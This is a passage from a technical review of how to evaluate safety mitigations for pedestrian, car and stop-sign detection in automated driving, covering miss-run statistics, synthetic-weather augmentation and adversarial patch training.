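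On the country road, RRC detected 14% of the labelled objects, yet its score of 0.79 counts as "very good" on the team's scale. That rating may be fair for the scene, but two objects make a very small test. The researchers also set the middle values of the multipliers by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into steps, rather than by fitting them to injury data. They say that the score does not guarantee a vehicle's safety, and *EPSM* (2025), which presents a newer metric for objects and lanes together, includes the same caveat. Anyone who uses a weighted score to judge a mitigation should choose the weights before seeing the results, since different weights might favour the other system.

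Sorting errors into categories avoids the need for weights. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2022) does this for CityPersons, a dataset of street scenes. Benchmarks on this dataset usually select a subset of pedestrians by their height in pixels and how much of each person is visible. This subset can exclude someone standing directly in front of the car while including many people far away.

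The team used pixel-level labels to classify each pedestrian as hidden by objects, hidden by other people, hidden by both or clearly visible. They then divided the clearly visible pedestrians by distance. At 30 km/h, with cautious assumptions about the road surface, an emergency stop takes about 22 metres including safety margins. A pedestrian at that distance is about 190 pixels tall, so the team counted visible pedestrians at least that tall as foreground and shorter ones as background. The validation images contain 348 foreground and 1,269 background pedestrians.

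False detections also fall into three categories. Some boxes are centred on a real pedestrian but are the wrong size, and others are close to one but badly placed. The rest, which the team calls ghost detections, are unrelated to any pedestrian and are the most likely to disrupt driving.

Feifel and colleagues trained 44 networks, 11 for each of four designs. On the standard benchmark, the design called MDLA-UP-34 came second, with an average miss rate of 10.5%, and FPN-ResNet-50 came last with 11.6%. The order changed when the team considered only foreground pedestrians and counted only ghosts as false detections. FPN-ResNet-50 was then second with 1.9%, and MDLA-UP-34 was last with 2.8%. The same design came first on both measures, but the standard benchmark would have misled someone choosing among the other three.

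Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues (2022) reported a similar difference in *Towards Safety-Aware Pedestrian Detection in Autonomous Systems*. They selected dangerous encounters by time to collision, the time until the car and the pedestrian would meet, and found that two networks with comparable performance differed significantly in the number of critical scenarios. These studies of pedestrian detection show that the choice of errors to count can decide which system appears safer, but none shows that a particular mitigation works.

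### A stopped car and fourteen missed frames

The weighting so far has mostly concerned where an object is, but how long the detector misses it can matter even more. Salay and colleagues consider a car approaching a stopped car in its lane. A lidar detector outputs detections ten times per second, and a tracker keeps each object until the detector has missed it nine times in a row.

Suppose the car starts at 40 km/h and brakes gently. In the worst case the team found, the software loses track of the stopped car when it is 19.65 metres away and the speed has fallen to about 29 km/h. The software then treats the road as clear and accelerates. After 0.48 seconds the car is travelling at about 34 km/h with roughly 15.5 metres left, almost exactly the distance it needs for an emergency stop, so it will crash if it accelerates any longer. At ten frames per second, 0.48 seconds rounds up to five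 frames, so the dangerous pattern is nine misses that lose the track and five more that lead to the crash. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) reuses this case to evaluate a runtime monitor.

The limit of fourteen misses in a row is specific to this example. The car in the example can brake at no more than 2.86 m/s², while Kaul and colleagues assume up to 10 m/s² for an emergency stop. A car with stronger brakes would tolerate a longer run of misses, and a faster car might tolerate only a shorter one.

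The probability of such a run depends on whether misses cluster. In the tests by Salay and colleagues, the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of ordinary frames. If misses were independent across frames, a miss would be followed by thirteen more with probability $0.052^{13}$, or about $2\times10^{-17}$. But consecutive frames show the same car from nearly the same angle, so if the detector misses it once because of an unusual shape, it will probably miss it again.

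Let $q$ be the probability that a miss persists to the next frame. A run that has begun then reaches 14 frames with probability

$$q^{13}.$$

For $q=0.9$ this is 0.25, and for $q=0.8$ it is 0.055, so lowering $q$ from 0.9 to 0.8 makes a run of misses less than a quarter as likely to become dangerous. $q$ will vary between objects and may change as the car gets closer, but this simple model shows how much the result depends on persistence.

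An average over frames can hide this completely. Take an invented test of 1,000 approaches to a stopped car, each lasting 50 frames. The detector misses the car in 2,000 isolated frames, and in 20 of the approaches it also misses the car for 25 frames in a row. Two mitigations then have very different effects:

| | Missed frames | Miss rate | Approaches with 14 or more misses in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
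| No mitigation | 2,500 | 5.0% | 20 |
| Mitigation A removes every isolated miss | 500 | 1.0% | 20 |
| Mitigation B cuts each long run to 10 frames | 2,200 | 4.4% | 0 |

Mitigation A reduces the miss rate by four-fifths, which would look excellent in a benchmark, but it leaves the hazard unchanged because the tracker would have bridged all the isolated misses it removes. Mitigation B removes the hazard, although it barely improves the average miss rate. A mitigation for this scenario should therefore be judged by the share of approaches that contain a dangerous run of misses.

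Salay and colleagues calculated the probability of at least 14 misses during an approach by assuming that the misses were independent, which gave an upper bound of about one dangerous approach in 10,000. They acknowledge that the assumption fails for unusual cars, which are the objects a perception network is likely to find difficult. For those cars, the true figure could be far higher than the bound.

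Ignoring duration altogether leads to the opposite problem. Salvi and colleagues, who used a different detector and dataset, treated every miss of a stopped car as a crash. With their miss rate of 0.23 and one stopped car every 500 metres, a car travelling at 40 km/h would crash about 18 times an hour. This assumption does not hide any danger, but the result is too pessimistic to show whether a mitigation helps.

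### Comparing the system with and without the mitigation

Once the error is defined, the most informative test runs the system on the same images with and without the mitigation. If the two versions are tested on different images, one may get easier ones. With the same images, each object has two results, and the versions differ only on objects that one finds and the other misses. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, compares the number of objects found only with the mitigation to the number found only without it.

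Suppose the old version misses 46 of 2,300 stop signs and the new version misses 23. The new version may find 23 of the signs missed before and lose none, or it may find 41 of them and miss 18 that the old version found. The miss rate halves in both cases, and both improvements are statistically significant at the 5% level. But in the second case the mitigation has introduced 18 errors. If those signs are all of one type, or all at close range, the car may have become more dangerous at some junctions.

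New errors can also be false detections. On one dataset, a lidar-only pipeline tested by Kaul and colleagues had 4,816 critical phantom cars and 696 critical misses, while their pipeline combining lidar with a camera had 454 phantom cars and 919 misses. Part of this difference may come from the confidence threshold, which was the same for all pipelines. Kaul and colleagues point out that a shared threshold does not put differently calibrated detectors at the same balance of precision and recall. A mitigation that only raises all confidence scores would find more objects at a fixed threshold, but so would the old network with a lower threshold. The network should therefore be compared with and without the mitigation at the same rate of false detections.

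If the mitigation changes how a network is trained, researchers need several training runs with it and several without it. Training starts from random values, so two networks trained in the same way make different errors. For the best of Feifel and colleagues' four designs, the average foreground miss rate over 11 runs was 3.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.2% to 4.4%. This implies a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points between runs. The difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, so a drop from 3.8% to 2.8% could easily be due to chance. Testing on more images would only measure the same two networks more precisely. A monitor added to a finished network does not require retraining the network, although the monitor itself may need several training runs.

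The test data must also have played no part in development. A network's performance usually fluctuates during training, and engineers keep the version that does best on a validation set. Feifel and colleagues chose their versions by the standard miss rate on the same validation images they used for their results, which makes the reported miss rates somewhat optimistic. This bias matters less for their main point, that the ranking depends on which errors are counted, than it would for a claim that a network misses only 1% of pedestrians. Tuning a mitigation on the test images would be worse, because it would help the mitigation but not the baseline.

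Finally, the test has to contain the real triggering condition. Software can add fog to clear images, which makes it easy to compare the same scene with and without fog. But a network trained on artificial fog may learn the peculiarities of that software, and testing it on more artificial fog would not reveal this. Testing the claim about stop signs in fog therefore requires pictures taken in real fog, preferably with the camera that the car will use.

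### How many objects a test needs

Rare errors require large tests. Suppose one group of objects is used to test the old version and another group to test the new one, and the miss rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, each group must contain about

$$n=7.85\times\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

objects. Showing a fall from 2% to 1% takes about 2,300 objects per group. A fall from 0.02% to 0.01% is also a halving, but it takes about 235,000. When the errors are a hundred times rarer, the test has to be about a hundred times larger.

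Testing both versions on the same objects can reduce the number of objects needed. If the mitigation corrects half the misses and introduces none, about 800 objects are enough to show the miss rate falling from 2% to 1%. If it corrects more but also introduces new misses, the test needs more objects. If the two versions' misses are unrelated, the test again needs about 2,300 objects, although both versions can use the same ones.

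The objects also have to be independent. A car that films a stop sign for five seconds at ten frames per second collects 50 images, but they all show the same sign in the same patch of fog. Counting them as 50 separate tests would make the result look far more certain than it is. For the stopped car, each approach counts as one test, so showing that dangerous runs fell from 2% to 1% would take about 2,300 separate approaches in each group. Separate signs may not be fully independent either if the team filmed them on the same foggy morning.

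Small groups make estimates uncertain even in large datasets. Salay and colleagues had 1,479 ordinary frames with a car ahead but only 67 from crowded scenes. The detector missed the car in three of the crowded frames (4.5%), but because the sample was so small, the upper limit they used for the miss rate was 11%. Crowded scenes made up about 3.5% of the data but accounted for almost 90% of the team's upper bound on dangerous approaches. Collecting more crowded scenes might have lowered that bound considerably without any change to the detector.

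Finding no errors is also weaker evidence than it seems. Of the 44 networks that Feifel and colleagues trained, 37 could detect all 348 foreground pedestrians if the confidence threshold was low enough, though this usually produced ghost detections too. The other seven each missed at most one. But even a network that misses none of 348 independent pedestrians could have a true miss rate of up to about 0.86%, at 95% confidence. That is more than forty times the 0.02% miss rate that the larger test above would start from.

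## Judging data augmentation and added training data

Engineers can add to a detector's training data by altering images they already have, generating new ones, or collecting real ones on the road. Altered and generated images are cheap and come with labels, but they are useful only if they improve detection in real fog and darkness.

### How added images can help

A network learns any pattern that helps it separate the classes in its training images. If those images show pedestrians only in daylight, it can rely on patterns that disappear after dark. Adding darkened copies of the images, with the same bounding boxes, makes those patterns less useful in training, so the network has to learn others.

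The simplest copies add noise, blur or a change of contrast, and they address brittleness. Synthetic fog takes more work, because fog hides distant objects more than near ones. The usual model computes each pixel of the foggy image $I$ from the clear image $J$, the colour of the fog $A$ and the distance $d$ to whatever the pixel shows:

$$I=J\,e^{-\beta d}+A\,(1-e^{-\beta d})$$

When the fog density $\beta$ is 0.02 per metre, the original image contributes 45% of the pixel value for a stop sign 40 metres away, but only 14% for one at 100 metres. *Style transfer* gives a photograph the texture of another picture, such as a painting, but keeps its shapes, so that the network relies less on texture.

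Simulators and image generators can fill gaps in the training data and supply rare critical situations. A simulator can stage and exactly label a scene in which a child runs out between parked cars, and a generator can turn a daytime photograph into a night scene. But Schnitzer and colleagues list problems with synthetic data as a separate safety concern, because a network trained on it may perform differently in operation.

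Real images can also contain things that nobody thought to simulate. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which many datasets lack because nobody foresaw them. A detector would generally classify scooter riders as pedestrians, and adding fog to a dataset without scooters doesn't correct that error. New recordings also address the concern that the production camera differs from the one used in development.

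### Early tests of synthetic and natural changes

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, measured how far detectors degrade on altered images. They applied 15 corruptions, including noise, blur, snow and fog, at five levels of severity, and averaged the results:

$$\mathrm{mPC}=\frac{1}{15\times5}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\sum_{s=1}^{5}\mathrm{AP}_{c,s}$$

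The benchmark's rules forbid training on the 15 test corruptions. On street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, the AP of a standard detector, Faster R-CNN, fell from 36.4 on clean images to 12.2 on corrupted ones. Training the same detector on the original images plus a stylised copy of each raised AP on corrupted images to 17.2 and left it almost unchanged on clean ones, at 36.3. Training on stylised images alone lowered AP on clean images to 28.5.

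They also tested the method on real driving images from the BDD100K dataset, after training on images taken in clear weather or by day. The last column below is calculated from their results.

| Test images | AP in good conditions | AP in the test condition | AP with stylised copies added | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 synthetic corruptions | 36.4 | 12.2 | 17.2 | 21% |
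| Densest synthetic fog | 36.4 | 18.7 | 26.2 | 42% |
| Real snow | 27.8 | 23.6 | 24.2 | 14% |
| Real night | 30.0 | 21.5 | 22.5 | 12% |

The detector had lost only 0.2 points in real rain, so there was almost nothing to recover. Michaelis and colleagues note that many of the "rainy" images show only wet roads. They conclude that robustness to synthetic changes is connected to robustness to natural ones, and the direction of the results supports this. But the gains on real images are at most one point of AP, and nobody could have predicted their size from the synthetic tests.

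Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, examined the connection on a much larger scale, with 204 image classifiers in 213 test conditions. A more accurate classifier usually does better on every test, so an improvement on difficult images may have nothing to do with robustness. The team therefore defined *effective robustness* as

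$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-b(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)),$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is the accuracy of classifier $f$ on the standard test, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ its accuracy on the changed images, and $b$ the accuracy on changed images that ordinary classifiers with the same standard score typically reach. If ordinary classifiers that score 80% on the standard test score 68% on the changed images, one that scores 80% and 70% has an effective robustness of two points.

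Effective robustness to synthetic corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs that researchers collected by repeating the procedure used for the original test set. The correlation was −0.05 for robustness to adversarial attacks. Only training on larger and more diverse datasets helped on several kinds of natural change, and it didn't help consistently. One network trained on 11,000 object classes instead of the usual 1,000 gained 2.1 points, while another trained on 300 million images lost 0.2.

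One exception was a combination of two augmentation methods, which gained 11.2 points on sculptures, paintings and other renditions of objects. The study covers classifiers, and its natural changes are mostly new collections of photographs and neighbouring video frames, so it is indirect evidence about detectors in bad weather. For a safety case, it mainly shows that a good score on synthetic corruptions cannot replace a test on real ones.

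### Why training on noise can hurt in fog

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) offer an explanation for why gains in one condition can come with losses in another. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies carry gradual changes in brightness, high frequencies carry fine detail, and both help a classifier. In one experiment, networks correctly classified more than half of a set of images from fine detail that people can barely see.

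The team measured which frequencies a corruption affects. They subtracted the original image $X$ from the corrupted version $C(X)$ and calculated how much of the difference passes a filter $H$ that keeps only high frequencies:

$$\frac{\lVert H(C(X)-X)\rVert^2}{\lVert C(X)-X\rVert^2}$$

The share is high for random noise and low for fog and reduced contrast. A network trained on noisy images learns to rely on low frequencies instead of fine detail, which helps when noise ruins the detail but hurts when fog changes the low frequencies. Adversarial training also shifts a network toward low frequencies.

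The table shows accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. Shot noise is graininess like that in photos taken in poor light.

| Training | Clean images | Shot noise | Low contrast | Fog | Average of 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3 | 67.7 | 82.3 | 90.0 | 77.3 |
| With random noise | 93.7 | 92.3 | 57.0 | 71.9 | 82.9 |
| Adversarial | 87.3 | 82.8 | 77.0 | 72.6 | 81.0 |
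| AutoAugment | 96.9 | 78.3 | 95.3 | 94.6 | 86.1 |

Training with noise raised average accuracy by more than five points, but it nearly tripled the error rate in fog, from 10% to 28%. Someone who saw only the average would recommend the method for a car that has to drive in fog. The experiment used synthetic fog and noise and tiny pictures, but the team found the same pattern on larger photographs, where training with noise cut accuracy in fog from 57% to 47%.

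The frequency account does not predict every result. Yin and colleagues also trained a network with noise that had the same frequency content as fog. This should have improved accuracy in fog, but in the heaviest fog it fell from 74% to 46%. They suspect that a network cannot easily learn to do without low frequencies because they hold so much of the information in natural images.

More varied augmentation avoided most of the losses. AutoAugment applies a mixture of transformations that an algorithm selected for accuracy on clean images. The team removed its brightness and contrast changes because the test contains them, and AutoAugment still improved accuracy on every corruption except pixelation. The team also trained on all the corruptions but one and tested on the one left out. Accuracy on Gaussian blur rose from 73% to 94%, probably because the training still included other kinds of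 blur, but accuracy in fog rose only from 90.0% to 90.6%. A test on a "new" corruption is therefore easy to pass if the training included a similar one.

### Artificial weather tested on real roads

Without augmentation, detectors can perform much worse in conditions missing from their training data. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them on ACDC, a dataset of real driving in fog, rain, snow and darkness. At night, mean average precision fell by between 50% and 63%. Their Faster R-CNN missed 41% of pedestrians in the clear daytime images and 61% at night, and the share of cars it missed rose from 19% to 32%.

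Fog barely reduced the same detectors' performance, which would be surprising if weather were the only difference between the test sets. In *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025) of Bosch found that objects in ACDC's bad-weather images are larger on average than those in its clear images, and that the fog images contain fewer of the object types that are hard to detect. These easier objects may have offset the effect of the fog. The comparison by Mahin and colleagues also uses two datasets from different sources, so it measures the effect of changing datasets as well as weather.

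The most direct evidence on missed pedestrians comes from George, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles*. They converted 4,266 labelled daytime street scenes into night scenes with three image generators, one of which they had developed. They further trained two daytime detectors on the generated images and tested them on real night images. The table gives the miss rate in per cent, averaged over nine confidence thresholds that allow from 0.01 to 1 false detections per image. Lowering a detector's threshold therefore cannot by itself produce a gain.

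| Added training images | Pedestron | YOLO26 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 19 |
| Night scenes from InstructPix2Pix | 37 | 29 |
| Night scenes from CycleGAN-Turbo | 21 | 21 |
| Night scenes from the team's generator | 16 | 18 |
| The same, plus a few real night images | 14 | 17 |
| 4,000 real night images | 14 | 16 |

With the team's generator, Pedestron missed about a fifth fewer pedestrians, and YOLO26 missed about a twentieth fewer. Pedestron's miss rate for partly hidden pedestrians fell from 31% to 25%. The other two generators made both detectors worse.

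A generated night scene keeps the bounding boxes from the daytime original. If the generator blurs a distant pedestrian into the background, the detector trains on a box with no visible pedestrian. George and colleagues discouraged this by penalising their generator whenever a fixed detector could no longer find the pedestrians. When they removed the penalty, YOLO26's miss rate rose to 19.8%, slightly above its starting point.

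Some of the improvement may come from new streets and people rather than from darkness, because the night scenes were made from daytime images that the detectors had not trained on. Training on the same images without converting them would have separated the two effects, but the study did not do this. The comparison between generators was also uneven, because the team had adapted its own generator to real night images from the same dataset and used the other two as supplied.

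The results for fog are weaker. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, trained detectors on synthetic fog and then on real foggy images. The real images came from a small set of 1,140, about 170 of which were kept for testing. The detector trained only on real fog reached a mean average precision of 25.5. Three versions trained on synthetic fog first averaged 25.9, 27.2 and 27.9, but the standard deviation between training runs was 1.1 to 1.4 points.

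The first round of training, which used more synthetic fog data and the usual settings, left the detector worse than one trained only on real fog. Raising the learning rate tenfold turned this loss into a gain of up to 1.2 points, but the gain comes from a single training run and is no larger than the variation between runs in the smaller experiment.

In both studies, the images' realism was a poor guide to their usefulness. People judged Mohamed and Huang's fog more realistic than an older method's in 93% of comparisons, but the older method had the highest average score in the detection test. In the night study, CycleGAN-Turbo's images were statistically closer to real night images than InstructPix2Pix's were, but they still did not help.

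Other evidence suggests that training on artificial weather can reduce errors in real weather. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) describes earlier studies in which training on synthetic fog improved segmentation in real fog, and training on synthetic rain improved detection in real rain. It also cites a comparison on BDD100K in which style transfer did better in real adverse weather than either hand-written effects or one family of image generators. A particular generator and detector still need their own test, since a plausible choice can nearly double the miss rate.

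### What real images add

Shapiro and colleagues compared artificial and real training images. All their detectors trained on ACDC's clear images. Some also trained on artificial fog, rain, snow and night images, and one on real images of those conditions. In real bad weather, detectors trained with simple image effects, such as darkening images and drawing raindrops on them, reached an average precision of 33.3. The best generated images, from an image generator trained on simulated scenes, raised this only to 33.9, while real images raised it to 39.1.

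For segmentation, the team also reported results without any added images, so readers can calculate how much of the benefit of real images the simple effects achieved. The scores are the mean overlap between predicted and true regions, in per cent.

| Condition | Clear images only | Simple effects added | Real images added | Share of the real-data gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 57.8 | 60.6 | 62.1 | 65% |
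| Rain | 78.7 | 79.5 | 82.4 | 23% |
| Snow | 77.0 | 77.8 | 82.5 | 15% |
| Fog | 83.5 | 83.3 | 85.5 | None |

Darkening a picture may be easier than adding snow to it. The generated images did no better than the simple effects at night. They raised the overall score further, but most of that extra gain came from clear weather.

These comparisons do not hold effort constant. People had to drive through snow to collect the real images and then label them, whereas software made the artificial ones from existing images. The real images also show new streets and road users, so their advantage does not come only from the weather. Real foggy images were the least useful kind for detecting objects in fog, so an engineer who matched the training images to the triggering condition would have chosen the worst available set. Foggy images gave an average precision of 44.6, against 51.1 for rainy images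 and 51.4 for snowy ones.

George and colleagues come closer to measuring how much labelling generated images can save. With generated images added, Pedestron needed only about 850 labelled night images to match its result with 4,000. That suggests a saving of almost four-fifths of the labelling, but they didn't train the detector on the 850 images alone. If those alone had brought the miss rate down to 15%, the generated images would have contributed very little.

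### Checks on a claimed improvement

The studies differ in which of the important checks they made.

| Study | Tested on a condition absent from training | Real images of the condition | Results by object | Good conditions tested again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michaelis and colleagues | Yes | Rain, snow, night | Average over classes | Yes, almost unchanged |
| Yin and colleagues | Yes | None | Average over classes | Yes, worse with noise training |
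| George and colleagues | No | Night | Small and hidden pedestrians | No |
| Mohamed and Huang | Other fog densities | Fog | Three classes, in synthetic weather | Yes, worse with fog training |
| Shapiro and colleagues | Yes | Fog, rain, snow, night | Average over classes | Yes, better for segmentation |

Testing again in good conditions matters because cars meet most objects in those conditions. Suppose 5% of the stop signs a car passes are in fog, and augmentation halves the miss rate for those signs from 2% to 1%. This prevents five misses per 10,000 signs. If the miss rate in clear weather also rises from 0.10% to 0.16%, that adds almost six misses, and the car misses more signs than before. George and colleagues made their night scenes from the daytime validation images, so they could no longer use those images as an independent daytime test.

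Results by class can reveal a problem that is not visible in the average. In the tests by Mahin and colleagues, average precision at night fell by 22% to 34% for cars but by 77% to 88% for buses, although the night images contain only 57 buses. Results by distance are rarer still. George and colleagues come closest, with separate results for small pedestrians, where Pedestron's miss rate fell from 17% to 14%. Small pedestrians are mostly far away, so that result is not evidence about people within braking distance.

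### Retraining on failures from the road

Images that cars send back after a failure avoid several of these problems. They come from the same camera the deployed system uses and contain the real condition that triggered the failure, even if nobody had listed that condition beforehand.

Images from a fleet arrive without bounding boxes, so labelling them is a bottleneck. A detector can label them automatically, but it makes the most mistakes in the conditions of interest. *WILD SAM* (Khatounabadi, 2026) filters out doubtful automatic labels from real harsh weather and combines the rest with simulated data. Average precision for 3D detection rose by up to 13%. This result supports the labelling step, but neither it nor the gains from real images in the other studies show that a fleet fails less often after engineers have collected its failures and retrained the network.

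Images of past failures make a misleading test set for judging whether data augmentation or added training data reduces errors. The ImageNet-A test set, for example, was built from pictures that one particular network had misclassified, and they were difficult mainly for that network. Taori and colleagues found that among more accurate networks, each extra percentage point of accuracy on the standard test came with a gain of at least eight points on ImageNet-A.

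The same would happen with stop signs. Suppose an old and a new network each miss 2% of signs, and their misses are unrelated. The new network would then find 98% of the signs that the old one missed, although it is no better overall. Real networks share many of their misses, so the apparent improvement would be smaller, but the test would still overstate the benefit of the update. To find out whether retraining worked, engineers should run both versions on new recordings selected by condition, such as every foggy junction on a given route, whether or not the old network failed there.

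## Judging adversarial training

Adversarial training prepares a network for inputs designed to make it fail, unlike fog and darkness, which occur by chance. Its value to a car depends on how well it works against such inputs, how often cars encounter them, and how much it worsens perception on ordinary roads.

### Changed pixels and objects in the scene

An *adversarial example* is an input deliberately altered so that a network gets it wrong, although a person would still recognise the object. No network can withstand every alteration, since an attacker could cover a stop sign with a sheet. Evaluations therefore start from a *threat model*, which specifies what the attacker can change, how much they can change it, and what they know about the network.

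Much of the research lets the attacker change pixel values directly, within a small limit. A typical limit is 4 steps per pixel on a scale from 0 to 255, which people can hardly see. An attacker would need access to the image data inside a car to do this. Willers and colleagues consider that threat probably negligible because the attack doesn't scale. But a printed sticker or a patterned shirt can affect every car that films it. Such a pattern covers only part of the picture but can change that part drastically. It also has to keep working as the distance, angle and light change.

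Attackers who know the network's parameters can design a pattern specifically for that network (a *white-box* attack). Others have to develop the pattern on a different network and hope it also works on the target (a *black-box* attack).

### The training objective

Ordinary training looks for parameters that give a low average error on the training images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced each image with the worst version that the threat model allows:

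$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\;L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta,\,y_i)$$

Here $N$ is the number of training images, $x_i$ is one of them, and $y_i$ is its correct label. The network's parameters are $\theta$, and the loss $L$ is high when the output is far from the label. The change to the image is $\delta$, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes that the threat model allows. The attacker picks the change in $\mathcal{S}$ that makes the loss highest (the inner maximum), and the developer chooses parameters that keep the loss low even under that change (the outer minimum).

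If developers could solve the inner problem exactly, a loss near zero would guarantee that no allowed change fools the network on those images. In practice, an algorithm searches for a damaging change in small steps and may stop short of the worst one. For any change $\delta_a$ that it finds,

$$L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta_a,\,y_i)\;\le\;\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\;L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta,\,y_i),$$

so a test with one attack can only underestimate the damage. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search 100,000 times for each of several images and reached similar losses every time. This suggests that the search gets close to the maximum, but does not prove it. Their network correctly classified 46% of small pictures from the CIFAR-10 dataset under the strongest attacks they tried, and more than 64% under black-box attacks.

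The objective covers only changes within $\mathcal{S}$. To prepare a detector for stickers, developers have to redefine $\mathcal{S}$ as strong changes within a small region of an object. The loss must also cover both boxes and labels, and one image may contain many objects to attack.

### Results for detectors

Researchers have made only a few early attempts to train networks against patches. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists among them a 2021 method by Metzen and others that used meta-learning, which trains a system to adapt quickly. The method in *PBCAT* adds small patches to objects in the training images and a faint change to the whole image.

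The detectors were trained on COCO and tested on how well they found people. The three attacks were a patch and two clothing patterns that covered most of the body. None of these attacks was used in training, and the attacker had full knowledge of the defended network. The table gives average precision for Faster R-CNN, in per cent, at an IoU of 0.5.

| Training | Photographs, no attack | Patch | Rendered scenes, no attack | AdvTexture clothing | AdvCaT clothing |
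|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2 | 37.3 | 86.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Faint changes to all pixels | 95.9 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Patches and faint changes | 95.4 | 77.6 | 92.5 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

These are large gains. The ordinary detector was almost useless against the clothing, while the best version scored more than 56 and lost less than a point on unattacked photographs. The clothing still lowered the best version's score by at least 32 points. The detectors also differ in more than their training images, because the method starts from a network that had already undergone adversarial training. The clothing tests used a computer-generated person in front of 130 background images, so they don't closely reproduce conditions on a street.

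The results depended heavily on the attack used in training. Faster R-CNN trained on square patches alone scored 35.4 under the patch attack, slightly worse than with ordinary training. For another detector, FCOS, training on faint pixel changes lowered the score under the patch attack from 53.9 to 29.9, while the combined method raised it to 58.0. A developer who has shown that a detector is robust to faint pixel changes therefore can't assume that stickers will do it less harm.

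Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, tested objects more directly relevant to driving. They trained a detector on stop signs with patches and then attacked stop signs and other objects. An attack succeeded if the detector missed the object, mislabelled it or placed its box badly. The ranges cover four patch designs for stop signs and two for each of the other objects.

| Attacked object | Attack success, ordinary training | Attack success, trained on patched stop signs |
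|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 38–85% | 9–19% |
| Traffic light | 44–73% | 23–48% |
| Car | 87–91% | 50–61% |
| Person | 59–69% | 65–68% |

The training protected stop signs well but barely protected people. Mean average precision on ordinary images fell from 56.2 to 53.9. Wu and colleagues were promoting a rival defence, which generates slightly different detectors for each frame, so they had little reason to optimise adversarial training. But the uneven protection fits a warning in *LipSSD* (2026) that such training usually depends on a specific attack goal, limit and loss, so its benefits may not transfer to other attacks.

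Changing the network's design can also help. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that a design called RobustDet beat two adversarial-training methods on both clean and attacked images, but its mean average precision still fell by at least 20 points under attack.

Adversarial training can make a network perform worse on clean images, and Yin and colleagues found that it can also make performance worse in fog.

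### Why defences that looked effective failed

Willers and colleagues name several defences that gave good results at first but that other researchers soon broke. One trained a network on the softened outputs of another, one compressed the image as a JPEG file, and others obscured the network's gradients. Gradients indicate how the loss changes with each pixel, and many attack algorithms follow them. If a defence makes the gradients useless, these attacks fail and the network looks robust, but damaging changes to the image still exist, and an attacker who knows about the defence can search for them in another way.

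Other defences work only on the kind of patch their designers had in mind. In tests by Wu and colleagues, Segment and Complete, a method that finds and removes suspicious patches, cut the success rate of square patches on people from 59% to 12%, but that of rectangular ones only from 69% to 64%. It made no difference to any of the four stop-sign attacks, so testing only square patches would have greatly overstated how well it works.

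The attackers in those tests did not adapt to Segment and Complete. When Li and colleagues let the attacker adapt to each defence, none of the ten defences that didn't use adversarial training scored above 6 on either clothing pattern. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compared 11 defences under 13 patch attacks on 11 detectors and also found that adaptive attacks can substantially bypass existing defences, though those with complex or random components were relatively robust.

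A sound evaluation therefore assumes that the attacker knows the defence, and it tries several search methods from many starting points. It includes patterns, sizes and object types that were absent from training. It should measure whether the detector still finds the attacked object, because in the 2025 benchmark this was a better guide to a defence's performance than how accurately the defence located patches. It should also report results without an attack, at the same rate of false detections. Even then, the measured robustness is an upper limit, because a better attack may lower it.

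Li and colleagues argue that tests on digital images are enough, because attacks usually succeed less often once printed. Digital tests are a reasonable way to test a detector against strong attacks. However, they do not measure at which distances a printed pattern works or for how many frames in a row, and a car's behaviour depends on both.

### From a fooled detector to a missed stop

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested five pairings of a published stop-sign attack with a detector. They filmed printed signs from 45 metres down to 4 metres and measured how often each detector missed the sign at each distance. They then deleted stop-sign detections at those rates in a driving simulator. The simulated car, which also had a tracker, a planner and controllers, made ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h).

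Averaged over distance, the attacks hid the sign from the detectors between 5% and 71% of the time, but the car never crossed the stop line. The attacks worked mainly when the sign was far away. In one case, the car needed about 15 metres to brake from 30 mph. The detector found the sign in 90% of frames when it was 15 to 20 metres away, so the tracker had registered the sign before the car had to brake.

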